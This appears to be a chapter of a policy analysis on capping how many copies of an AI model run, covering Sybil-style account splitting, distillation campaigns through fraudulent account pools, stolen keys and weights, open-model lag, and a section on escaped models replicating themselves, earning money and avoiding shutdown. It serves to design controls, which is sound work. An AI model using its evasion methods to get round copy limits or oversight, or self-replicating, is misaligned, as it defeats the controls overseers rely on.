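An inspector can confirm that a provider is running 200,000 copies without knowing how many people are behind them. If each account may run 50 copies, a customer who wants 500 can open ten accounts under ten names. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many to get round a per-person limit. It threatens any rule that depends on knowing who is behind an account, including per-customer limits and most group caps.

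### Why a provider can't count people by itself

John Douceur of Microsoft Research, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), studied networks of computers that have no central authority and know one another only through messages. He made the conditions easy for the honest computers. Every message arrives, for example, and nobody can break the encryption. Even so, a computer can confirm directly that two strangers are different only by setting them a task that one of them couldn't do alone, such as a puzzle that takes a lot of computation. Douceur proved four limits on such checks, and each has a counterpart for AI accounts:

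1. A party with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant can pose as ρ participants. If a provider charges $20 for an account so that students can afford one, a company with $1 million can buy 50,000.
2. Unless all the checks happen at the same moment, one party can pose as any number of participants, because it can use the same resources again for each check. Someone who passes a video check on Monday may pass it under another name on Tuesday.
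3. If existing members can vouch for new ones, a large enough group of cheats can admit any number of false members. A provider that let customers approve other customers would have this problem.
4. If the honest checkers don't coordinate, even a party with few resources can multiply. With C checkers, of whom q must vouch for each newcomer, it can obtain C ÷ q identities, rounded down. If nine providers accept anyone whom three of them have checked, one person can hold three identities.

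Without a trusted authority on identity, preventing one user from posing as many would require participants with nearly equal resources and simultaneous checks across the whole system. Douceur considers both conditions unrealistic for a large network, and AI customers, who range from students to governments, clearly don't meet the first.

A provider has an advantage over Douceur's computers because it controls all of its own accounts. But it can't see which person is behind each one, so it relies on banks, phone companies and email services to tell people apart. Douceur warns that a system that relies on others this way can lose its protection through a seemingly unrelated change, such as a privacy feature that made internet addresses less useful for identifying computers. Virtual payment cards and disposable email addresses similarly make it harder to tell who is behind an AI account. They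 help ordinary people protect their privacy, but they also make a new card number weak evidence of a new person.

According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks. It requires a central body to give each person exactly one identity, and Douceur offers no method for ensuring this.

### Lessons from botnets

A botnet is a network of hijacked devices controlled by one operator, who can use it to flood a website with traffic. Limiting the traffic from each device doesn't help much because no single device has to send a lot.

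The Mirai botnet, which spread in 2016, is one of the best-measured examples. Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked it for seven months in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017). It infected routers and cameras by trying a fixed list of 64 default usernames and passwords. Bursztein, one of the researchers, describes in *Inside Mirai the infamous IoT Botnet* (2017) an attack on the hosting company OVH that, by OVH's figures, reached one terabit a second from 145,000 devices. That is about 7 megabits a second from each device, roughly what it takes to stream one high-definition film. A per-device limit strict enough to stop the attack would also have blocked many ordinary customers.

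Websites face a similar problem with credential stuffing, in which criminals try passwords leaked from one website on another. Suppose a website allows five failed logins an hour from each internet address. An attacker with 100,000 addresses could make 500,000 failed attempts an hour without breaking the limit. Residential proxies, services that route traffic through home internet connections, can supply these addresses and make the attempts appear to come from ordinary households. If the site normally has 10,000 failed logins an hour, its operator will notice the increase immediately, but won't be able to tell from the total which visitors are responsible.

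Defences against Mirai had mixed results. When it attacked the blog of the security journalist Brian Krebs, the company that protected the site stopped doing so, and Krebs moved to Project Shield, a free service from Google. At the end of September 2016, Mirai's apparent author published its code. The researchers later identified 33 separate groups of control servers, although some probably had the same operator. Shutting down one group would have left the others running. Police arrested the operator of one large variant, who received a suspended sentence in Germany.

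Mirai grew from about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours to a peak of 600,000 at the end of November 2016, then shrank to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. These figures don't show which defence caused the five-sixths drop. Even with 100,000 devices, the botnet was more than two-thirds the size of the one OVH counted when it was attacked.

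Bursztein recommends that manufacturers limit login attempts and eliminate factory-set passwords. The second change would have done more against the Mirai botnet. At one guess a minute, trying a list of 64 passwords takes about an hour, so a limit would have delayed each infection only slightly. Without factory-set passwords, the attacker would have had to work to break into each extra device. A provider that wants to stop people from splitting their work across accounts likewise needs to make each extra account hard to get.

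### Fraudulent accounts at AI companies

The best evidence about AI accounts comes from distillation campaigns, in which one developer collects the outputs of a competitor's model to train its own. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large pools of accounts. One reseller had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

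Later campaigns were larger. Anthropic told American senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total at over 151 million exchanges for May through July. Either the campaign grew very quickly after the first count or Anthropic had initially missed much of it.

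The last column of this table divides Anthropic's figures to give a rough average.

| Campaign | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, disclosed in February | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 in total |
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 a day |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 273 | 770,609 | About 280 a day |
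| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | About 13 a day |
| Moonshot, ten days of relayed customer requests | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 6 a day |

These campaigns needed few simultaneous copies. If each of Alibaba's exchanges took a minute, Little's law gives an average of 3 million × 60 ÷ 86,400, or about 2,100 copies running at once on its busiest day. That is about 1% of a total cap of 200,000 and less than one copy per account. Even if each exchange took five minutes, each account would have averaged about three copies. A limit of 50 copies per account would not have stopped the largest distillation campaign Anthropic has measured.

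A provider also can't apply a limit to each user when the users don't know that they are using its model. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded requests from its own customers to Claude during its campaign and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from Moonshot's model.

China's embassy has called the wider American accusation of industrial-scale distillation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has argued for tighter chip export controls, so it has an interest in how governments see these campaigns. Outsiders can't check most of its attributions. But the basic facts about account pools don't depend on who ran them, and Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate how often customers get past its own controls.

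### Stolen keys

Some attackers use other people's accounts instead of opening their own. A customer's software proves its identity to the provider with a secret access key, and anyone who obtains the key can run copies at the customer's expense.

Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransoms, took a victim's AI keys from the victim's software suppliers. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Identity checks wouldn't have prevented this, because the key's real owner would have passed them.

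A limit on each customer helps when a key is stolen, because it also limits the thief. A thief who used the whole Claude Fable 5.2 allowance on Anthropic's highest standard tier, about 267 copies, for three weeks would get about 135,000 copy-hours. If the customer needed only ten copies and had asked the provider to set the limit there, the thief would get about 5,000. Keys that expire after a few hours would reduce the loss further, unless the thief could also steal the means of renewing them.

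### What N copies cost

Suppose each account may run k copies and costs c to obtain and keep for as long as the attacker needs it. Then the accounts for N copies cost about

cN ÷ k.

A provider can raise this cost by lowering k or by raising c. Lowering k inconveniences honest customers who need many copies. Identity checks raise the price of opening an account, and detection raises c by forcing the attacker to replace accounts that the provider has banned. If a new account costs a, lasts L days on average before a ban, and the attacker needs it for D days, then

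c = a × (1 + D ÷ L).

The 1 is the first account, and D ÷ L is the expected number of replacements. The next table uses invented prices for an attacker who wants to run 10,000 copies for 90 days. With 50 copies per account, the attacker needs 200 accounts at any one time.

| Defence | Price of one account (a) | Average life (L) | Cost of all accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak checks, slow detection | $5 | 90 days | $2,000 |
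| Weak checks, fast detection | $5 | 3 days | $31,000 |
| Identity checks, slow detection | $200 | 90 days | $80,000 |
| Identity checks, fast detection | $200 | 3 days | $1,240,000 |
| The same, with 5 copies per account instead of 50 | $200 | 3 days | $12,400,000 |

In this example, identity checks multiply the cost by 40 and fast detection multiplies it by 15.5. The effects compound, so together they multiply it by 620.

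The price of accounts matters much less to an attacker who pays for the copies' usage. At 50 tokens a second, 10,000 copies generate about 3.9 trillion tokens in 90 days. At $10 per million tokens, that costs $39 million, so even $1.24 million for accounts adds only about 3%. The price of accounts matters most to people who avoid most of the usage bill through free trials, stolen cards or flat-rate subscriptions. A wealthy company or a state would probably pay for the accounts without much thought.

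A user can cheaply disguise a large group of agents as many small teams. The July break-in involved 1,200 agents. Under a limit of ten per account, running that many would take 120 accounts, which would cost $600 at $5 each. Identity checks would raise the total to $24,000, which might deter a lone criminal but not an intelligence agency. The agents could exchange messages through a server the provider doesn't control, and they would look to the provider like 120 unrelated teams, each within the group cap.

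### Finding accounts that belong together

So far the example assumes that the provider finds accounts one at a time. If the provider can link them, a larger pool is riskier for the user. Suppose each fraudulent account has a 0.1% chance of being detected each day, and that detecting one exposes the whole pool. A pool of m accounts then has a 1 − 0.999ᵐ chance of being exposed each day, which is 18% for 200 accounts and over 99% for 5,000.

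In its February cases, Anthropic identified the accounts by their identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against them together. But when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic also announced stricter checks on some kinds of account in February, and it later found campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. Better detection may account for part of the increase, but the earlier measures had not ended the practice.

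The most lasting success that Anthropic reports came from making the accounts less useful. Zhipu tried to extract cyber skills from Claude Fable, but the model's safeguards degraded the results and Zhipu eventually gave up. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because they thought the safeguards on those were weaker. Fable's safeguards also didn't protect it from every kind of distillation. Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train its own model, according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI.

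The three agencies recommend that AI companies look for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, subscriptions with far more use than their price suggests, and traffic on the scale of a whole business. They also want companies to compare records with cloud providers and resellers, since attackers spread requests across many routes and switch automatically when one closes. The White House plans to share information about such campaigns with American AI companies, according to ASIS International. This sharing partly addresses the problem Douceur describes in his fourth result, that checkers who don't coordinate can each accept the same person under a different name.

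The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. This makes the data less valuable without alerting the attacker, but customers whom the provider suspects by mistake would also get worse answers without knowing why.

Such mistakes could easily outnumber the correct findings. Suppose 3,500 of a provider's 10 million accounts are fraudulent, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of honest accounts. It flags about 3,150 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 honest ones, so about three-quarters of the flagged accounts are honest. A provider should therefore respond to a single warning sign with a further check rather than a ban. Anthropic can require users it suspects to verify their identity, and bans those who fail.

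### Where the comparison with botnets fails

Opening another account with an AI provider adds no chips, whereas each camera hijacked for a botnet adds to the operator's total capacity. All the accounts draw on the same replicas, and a counter in the serving system can refuse the next copy without identifying the user who requested it. If the cap is 200,000, a user with accounts under 20,000 false names still can't bring the total to 200,001.

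Splitting work across accounts gets around limits on each customer. It also gets around group caps when the provider can't tell that the accounts belong together. It doesn't get around a cap on the total number of copies, as long as that cap covers every place where the provider's model runs. Anthropic found that resellers spread their traffic across its own service and other companies' cloud platforms, so if each platform counted copies separately, the combined total could exceed the limit.

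A total cap also creates a new reason to cheat. Suppose demand exceeds the cap of 200,000 copies and the provider divides them equally among 100,000 honest accounts, two for each. If someone adds 20,000 false accounts, each account's share falls to about 1.7, and that person gets about 33,000 copies, a sixth of the total. Honest users lose those copies even though the provider never exceeds the cap. The victim of a botnet can survive by adding capacity, as Krebs did when he moved his site, but a provider at its legal limit can't run more copies to make up the loss.

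In other ways the provider is better placed than a botnet's victim. It can read the requests unless it has promised not to, it knows how each account pays, and it can stop copies that are already running. When it closes an account, the attacker can no longer use that account's capacity, whereas an attacker can still use a hijacked camera against other websites after one website blocks it.

### Identity checks, privacy and access

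Banks must verify their customers' identities, a practice known as "know your customer". Ansari cites a proposal by Egan and Heim to require the same of companies that rent out computing power for advanced AI. That approach suits a few large customers who book chips for long jobs, but a model provider handles huge numbers of small requests, many of them from software rather than people. Ansari also points out that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs doesn't.

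Checking every user's identity would be a heavy burden when most people never approach the limit. A provider could let anyone run one or two copies and require proof of identity only for larger allowances. Since Alibaba's accounts probably averaged less than one copy each, the threshold should also depend on total use. If accounts without verified identities were limited to 100 exchanges a day, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 of them on its busiest day instead of 3,500. Moonshot's relay sent about six requests a day from each account, so it would still have been well under the limit.

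Stricter checks most burden people who have few alternatives. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters used these routes most often, but students, independent researchers and small companies get access through the same routes. Some people have no accepted identity documents, and a dissident may have good reason not to give a real name to a company that a government could order to disclose it.

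Stored identity documents also attract thieves. In one break-in that Anthropic describes, the ShinyHunters affiliates stole hundreds of thousands of national identifiers from a technology company. Criminals can use such records to pass identity checks in other people's names, so a large enough leak lowers c again for everyone who buys the data.

A separate organisation could reduce the loss of privacy by checking each person's documents and issuing them one anonymous certificate for each AI provider. The provider would learn that the holder is a real person who hasn't registered before, but not who they are. The organisation would serve as the trusted authority that Douceur's result requires, and providers wouldn't need to collect passports themselves. Certificates couldn't stop people from selling or lending them, however. The three security agencies report that Chinese companies already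 buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, so many people may be using even a verified account.

Whether a government should require identity checks depends on the kind of cap. A total cap needs none, because the provider only has to count copies. A group cap on the most dangerous models does need them, and the case for checking every customer is strong there. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the public. A provider with only a small number of approved customers can realistically find out who each of them is.

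## Distilled, stolen and openly released models

Even a provider that knows all its customers can cap only the copies it runs itself or through cloud partners. Anyone else with the weights can run them on a serving system that never connects to the provider's counter. Someone with a different model of similar ability doesn't need the weights. Copies can end up outside a cap in four ways.

| How it happens | Who runs the copies | Who could still limit the number |
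|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes the weights | Anyone with enough chips | Hosting companies, chip owners and their governments |
| Someone steals the weights | The thief, and anyone the thief shares them with | Cloud companies that recognise the model, police, or the thief's own government |
| Another developer distils a model of similar ability | That developer and its customers | That developer and its government |
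| The model copies itself to outside machines | The model, without anyone's permission | The machines' owners, hosting companies, and the banks that handle any money it earns |

A developer that publishes its weights could write a copy limit into the licence. Lambda, which rents out AI chips, notes that the licence for the Chinese model Kimi K3 has a clause on offering the model as a service. A developer could enforce a clause like that by suing a hosting company, but a criminal would ignore it. Nobody can recall the weights later, which is why AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, calls the misuse risk from openly releasing a dangerous model irreversible. A government that wants to cap a model's copies therefore also has to stop its developer from publishing the weights.

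### How far open models trail

Three large open models came out in late 2026: Mistral Large 4 from the French company Mistral, Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot, and Ergo from Amazon. Amazon (2026) compared them with leading closed models. The table shows results from four of the tests, each scored out of 100.

| Model | DeepSWE (public coding test) | AI SWE (Amazon's private coding test) | Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's private test of long tasks) | Terminal-Bench Science (public) |
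|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo (open) | 74.2 | 65.4 | 20.5 | 21.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 77.9 | 58.6 | 13.1 | 35.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 (open) | 59.1 | 39.4 | 7.5 | 3.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 75.2 | 78.7 | 72.6 | 70.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 71.2 | 80.8 | 44.9 | 67.9 |

The best open model beats both closed ones on the public coding test, but on long tasks Fable scores three and a half times as high as Ergo. Amazon had no commercial reason to exaggerate that difference. A break-in or a research project takes many steps, so open models are probably further behind on the work a cap is meant to limit than on ordinary programming.

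The newest estimate of the lag comes from Raschka (2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* measures each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a combined index. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

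Other measurements mostly give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably more accurate. Barry measured the cyber skills of the best open model, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

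It isn't clear whether open-weight models are catching up with the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI later found a lag of four months for early 2026. But The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI found the lag on cyber skills had fallen from 6–10 months to 4–7 months.

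Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also suggests that open models are catching up. It estimates that the length of task they can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can currently handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months and then pull ahead. The trend probably won't last that long, because many open models learn from closed ones and so are unlikely to overtake them.

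### The time a cap buys

If a cap covers only one model, the lag is roughly how long it takes before people can get similar work from a model without a cap. Let D be the number of copies that would run without the cap, C the cap, and L the lag in days. Until an open model catches up, the cap prevents

24 × L × (D − C) copy-hours.

If a million copies would otherwise run, a cap of 200,000 prevents about 1.8 billion copy-hours over Kimi's 93 days, or about 3.8 billion over the six and a half months that Barry's estimate suggests for cyber skills. After either period, some of the prevented work can move to the open model.

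AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before attackers have similar skills without the safeguards. A cap helps only if it leaves defenders enough copies. Raschka points out that laboratories may reach a given score privately before they release a model. A cap on internal use could therefore start earlier and give defenders more time.

The protection from a cap weakens in stages. Several months after a frontier model appears, anyone with a large server can run a comparable one. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. Once people can run such models on their own computers, nobody could realistically count the copies.

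### What it takes to run a large open model

Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token, according to TrustList's *Ergo*, an entry in a software directory. At four bits (half a byte) per weight, the model would take up 550 GB. Its files total 626 GB, probably because some weights are stored with more than four bits. Chips need to hold nearly all of this in memory because each token uses a different selection of weights.

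A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 GB of chip memory, as Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* notes. Loading Ergo leaves 502 GB. Suppose that the software needs 100 GB as working space, and that each token of context takes 70 kilobytes. That is about what DeepSeek's V3 needs with a method that shrinks contexts roughly tenfold, and Ergo may need more or less. The remaining 400 GB could hold:

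- about 1,140 conversations of 5,000 tokens each, the average in DeepSeek's service
- about 48 coding agents, each with a context of 119,000 tokens

The chips are too slow to run 1,140 conversations at once at a reasonable speed. Each token takes 2 × 55 billion = 1.1 × 10¹¹ operations, and eight H200s can perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 8% efficiency, the figure worked out earlier for DeepSeek, they generate about 5,800 tokens a second. At 50 tokens a second per copy, one server can therefore run about 116 short conversations, limited by computing speed, or 48 coding agents, limited by memory.

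| User | H200 chips | Short conversations | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server | 8 | 116 | 48 |
| Small company with five servers | 40 | 580 | 240 |
| Large cloud customer | 10,000 | 145,000 | 60,000 |

Real services may run fewer copies, because many customers want faster answers or longer contexts. A sample configuration in vLLM's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B BF16*, for a model that also uses 55 billion weights per token, allows only 16 simultaneous streams. CoreWeave, a cloud company, tested Kimi K3 with 1 to 32 users at a time. But vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports speeds of up to 370 tokens a second for each user, so one such copy would count as more than seven under a cap with a reference speed of 50 tokens a second.

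Running 200,000 short conversations with Ergo would take about 13,800 chips. At the 2025 price used earlier for H100s, they would cost about $430 million. A small company couldn't afford that, but the chips would amount to less than 1% of Colossus 2's capacity. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so a site with two of these H200 servers could run 96 coding agents and still go unmonitored under Scher and colleagues' agreement.

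Other open models need similar or larger machines. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) says the model needs an eight-chip server with more than 1 TB of chip memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights take up 1.56 TB, more than eight H200s can hold, but Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) describes it running on eight of Nvidia's newer B300s. NVIDIA (2026) explains how to run what it calls frontier-class models across eight of its DGX Spark desktop machines. These would be much slower than a server, but they fit in an ordinary office, where an inspector is unlikely to look.

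### Stolen weights

Developers can also lose control of weights they didn't choose to publish. In March 2023, The Verge reported that the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model had leaked online about a week after Meta began offering them to approved researchers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights, so securing the serving system alone isn't enough to protect them.

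Limiting a server's upload speed in hardware is a useful defence against theft because the weight files are so large. A thief with a connection of one gigabit a second could copy 1.56 TB of weights in about three and a half hours. But a server that only answers customers doesn't need such a fast connection. If it runs 700 copies that each send out 200 bytes of text a second, it sends 140 kilobytes a second in total. At that rate, stealing the weights through the connection would take about four months, even if the thief blocked all the answers to use its full capacity. The limit wouldn't stop someone from walking out with a disk that holds the weights.

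A cap on copies gives little protection after a theft. The thief can run as many copies as the available chips allow, perhaps 116 for a criminal with one server and 145,000 for a state with 10,000 chips. Cloud companies could search for the stolen files by comparing digital fingerprints, but the thief could defeat a simple fingerprint by changing a few weights slightly. The companies would then have to identify the model by testing how it behaves.

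A stolen model is easier to contain than a published one if the thief keeps it secret. A state that stole a model for its own use would have good reason not to let rivals copy it, so that state's supply of chips would limit how many copies could run. A criminal who posted the weights online would remove that limit.

### How distillation works

A competitor can also get much of a model's ability without touching its weights, by distilling it. Engineers call the original model the teacher and the new one the student, and the process has four steps:

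1. The student's developer writes or collects a large number of questions and tasks.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, including any visible reasoning and the steps an agent takes.
3. It discards bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers one token at a time.

The student is an imperfect copy of the teacher. It learns best what the questions cover, and it may do worse on long tasks that involve situations the teacher never demonstrated. But the student's developer can run any number of copies of it without contacting the teacher's provider.

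### Would a cap slow distillation?

The 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would total about 317 billion tokens if answers averaged 2,100 tokens, as they do in Huawei's commercial workload. A service capped at 200,000 copies can generate 10 million tokens a second, or 864 billion a day. Three months of distillation on this scale would therefore use less than nine hours of the service's full output.

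A distiller has to share the service with other customers. The next table assumes that it gets 1% of the output.

| Cap | Full output in a day | Time for the distiller to collect 317 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 copies | 864 billion tokens | 37 days |
| 20,000 copies | 86 billion tokens | About 1 year |
| 2,000 copies | 8.6 billion tokens | About 10 years |

A cap of 200,000 wouldn't have slowed Alibaba, since the campaign took longer than 37 days. The lower caps would have if a campaign needs this many answers, but it may need fewer. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 reported training several smaller models on about 800,000 samples, most of them reasoning examples from R1. At 5,000 tokens each, those come to 4 billion tokens. A distiller with 1% of the output could collect that many in about 46 days under the cap of 2,000, and in under five days under the cap of 20,000.

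A provider would slow distillation more by controlling who gets a model's answers than by limiting how many copies run at once. For the most dangerous models, a low cap would probably come with a short list of approved customers anyway.

### How much distillation explains

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation is a common technique and isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that during talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice.

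In the same article, an unnamed American official said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official works for a government that wants to justify restrictions, and people close to the developers may want to credit the developers' own research. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without the American outputs, which only a company with a frontier-scale training budget could do properly.

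The companies seem to find the outputs valuable, since they ran large campaigns and kept replacing banned accounts to get more. The size of the campaigns doesn't show how far behind the companies would be without the outputs. If the American official is right, stopping distillation would lengthen the lag, and each cap would provide more time. If distillation is one factor among several, Chinese developers would still catch up with a capped model, but somewhat later.

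### Should a distilled model inherit its teacher's compute?

A limit on training compute misses distilled models if it counts only the student model's own training. Aguirre's appendix, published by Keep the Future Human, avoids this by adding the teacher's training to the student's total. If a teacher took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the student took 10²⁵, the student's total is 5.1 × 10²⁶. With two such teachers, the total would be 1.01 × 10²⁷, just over Aguirre's proposed limit of 10²⁷, and the rule would prohibit the student.

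A regulator could look for three kinds of evidence of distillation. The student's developer should have records of where its training data came from. The teacher's provider can search its logs for answers that match that data. The provider can also put harmless, unusual wording in a small share of its answers and later test whether the student has learned it. If it marked one answer in 10,000, a campaign of 151 million exchanges would collect about 15,000 marked answers. If the distiller removed 99% of them, about 150 would remain, which might be too few for the student to learn the wording.

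Proving that a model was not distilled is harder. Much of the recent text on the web comes from chatbots, so a student model could pick up a teacher's phrases even if the student's developer never used the teacher. If a regulator applied Aguirre's definition strictly, almost every new model's compute total would include the compute of several popular chatbots. The regulator would need to exempt models trained on less than a set amount of teacher output.

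The rule is also a poor basis for capping copies, because a student model trained on a thousand answers inherits as much compute as one trained on a billion, even if it is far less capable. Capability tests are a better basis, as they are for other models, though inherited compute could help a regulator decide which students to test first.

### Models that copy themselves

A model might also leave its provider's control without help from a competitor or a thief. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) examines a scenario much like Shulman's, in which an escaped AI earns money to obtain more chips and avoids attempts to shut it down. METR found no decisive barrier to sufficiently capable AIs growing to a population equivalent to thousands or even millions of people. It reached this judgement about future systems by reasoning about each step rather than by observing a real case.

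AISI tested five models on parts of this process in *RepliBench* (2025) and concluded that none was a credible threat at the time. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of 20 kinds of task, but on only 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. The models struggled most to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. These results are from April 2025, so they are weak evidence about today's much stronger models. The agents in the July 2026 incident broke into outside computers, one of the skills a model would need to spread.

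A model's size limits where it can spread. The cameras and routers in the Mirai botnet couldn't have held even a tiny fraction of Ergo's 626 GB. An escaped model of that size would need to hijack or rent AI servers, and their owners might notice. If chips rented for $3 an hour each, an eight-chip server would cost $576 a day. If the server ran 48 agents, each would have to earn only $12 a day to cover the rent. Paying for a server therefore seems easier than finding a cloud company that doesn't ask who the customer is.

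Cloud companies could slow the spread by refusing customers they can't identify, and banks could freeze accounts. A smaller model that runs on consumer hardware would be harder to contain, because many more machines could host it.

### Would users move to uncapped models?

Critics of a strict cap can argue that it would push people towards uncapped models with weaker safeguards. Open models are already heavily used. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts them, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March. Fireworks's volume would equal about 2 million copies each writing 50 tokens a second at DeepSeek's ratio of reading to writing, or about 31,000 at the coding agents' ratio. Lower prices also make switching easier. Mozilla found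 an open model that scored two points below Claude Fable 5 at 30% of the price.

Whether the move cancels out the benefit depends on two numbers. Let s be the share of blocked copies that people replace with copies of an uncapped model, and r the risk from each replacement relative to the copy it replaces. The cap then removes

1 − s × r

of the risk from the blocked copies. If half the copies move and each replacement is 1.5 times as risky, only a quarter of the benefit remains. If 80% move and the risk doubles, the cap makes things worse.

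The value of r could be above or below 1. An open model is usually less capable, which lowers the risk, but its user can remove its safeguards. Ansari finds that retraining a model disables controls built into it, while controls on the platform that runs it can survive. For an honest company that moves its customer-service agents to Ergo, r is probably close to 1 or lower. For an attacker it could be much higher, though many attackers would choose a model without safeguards even if there were no cap.

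Supporters of a cap can reply that open models still need chips, and most users rent those chips. Ansari cites work by Heim and colleagues that describes how cloud companies could keep records, verify compliance and enforce AI rules. A government could require every hosting company to count the copies of each open model and report the counts to a shared counter, so that one cap could apply to the combined total. Fireworks' size supports this reply as well as the criticism, since a rule for that one company would cover a very large number of copies.

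This would work best against large groups. Running 1,200 coding agents on Ergo, as many as took part in the July incident, would require 25 servers with 200 chips in total. Renting them at $3 an hour per chip would cost $14,400 a day, and buying them would cost over $6 million, so most attackers would probably rent and have to deal with a hosting company. A group of ten needs only about a fifth of one server, and nobody is likely to notice it among ordinary customers. Ansari also cites Alexander's argument that efficient open models make control through a few cloud companies partly obsolete.

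Limits on chip sales reach people who own their machines, but they cap copies only very loosely. Caputo describes a US rule from January 2025 that would have limited each country in much of the world to 50,000 advanced chips a year unless buyers met security requirements. With Ergo, 50,000 H200s could run about 725,000 short conversations at once. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025.

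Current policy barely covers open models. The White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk cover certain closed models but reportedly not open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Washington also considered banning open models but decided against it, Mozilla reports. Restricting them would take a tool away from defenders. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, another expert in the article, calls that overstated, because attackers can change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

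The critics are probably right about a strict cap on a model that open competitors have nearly matched. Many users would switch to those competitors within weeks, so the cap would remove little risk unless hosting companies had to enforce it too. The critics' case is weaker when a closed model has a dangerous ability that no open model has yet. Users can't get that ability by switching, so the cap works until an open model catches up, and governments could use those months to set up the shared counter.

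## Comparing a cap with other controls and testing it

A government with a few months before open models catch up could use the time for other controls instead of a cap. Most of the current debate is about pacing, or choosing how fast AI development proceeds. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing would involve, and that calling for it is much easier than defending any of the flawed ways to do it. The AI Futures Project has come closest to explaining what it would involve.

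### Four ways to pace development

*How to pace the US frontier*, a post by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), describes the project's four options. The simplest, which they see as a stopgap, is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those a company keeps for itself. A regulator could enforce the pause by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Auditors would only have to confirm that no chips were training or improving a model.

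Compute floors would let development continue slowly. For example, if at least 70% of a company's computing power had to serve customers and at least 25% had to go to safety research, at most 5% would be left for making models more capable. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that counted capabilities research as safety research would bear the whole cost and give the results to its competitors. The safety floor would start at about 5% and rise if companies used that computing power well.

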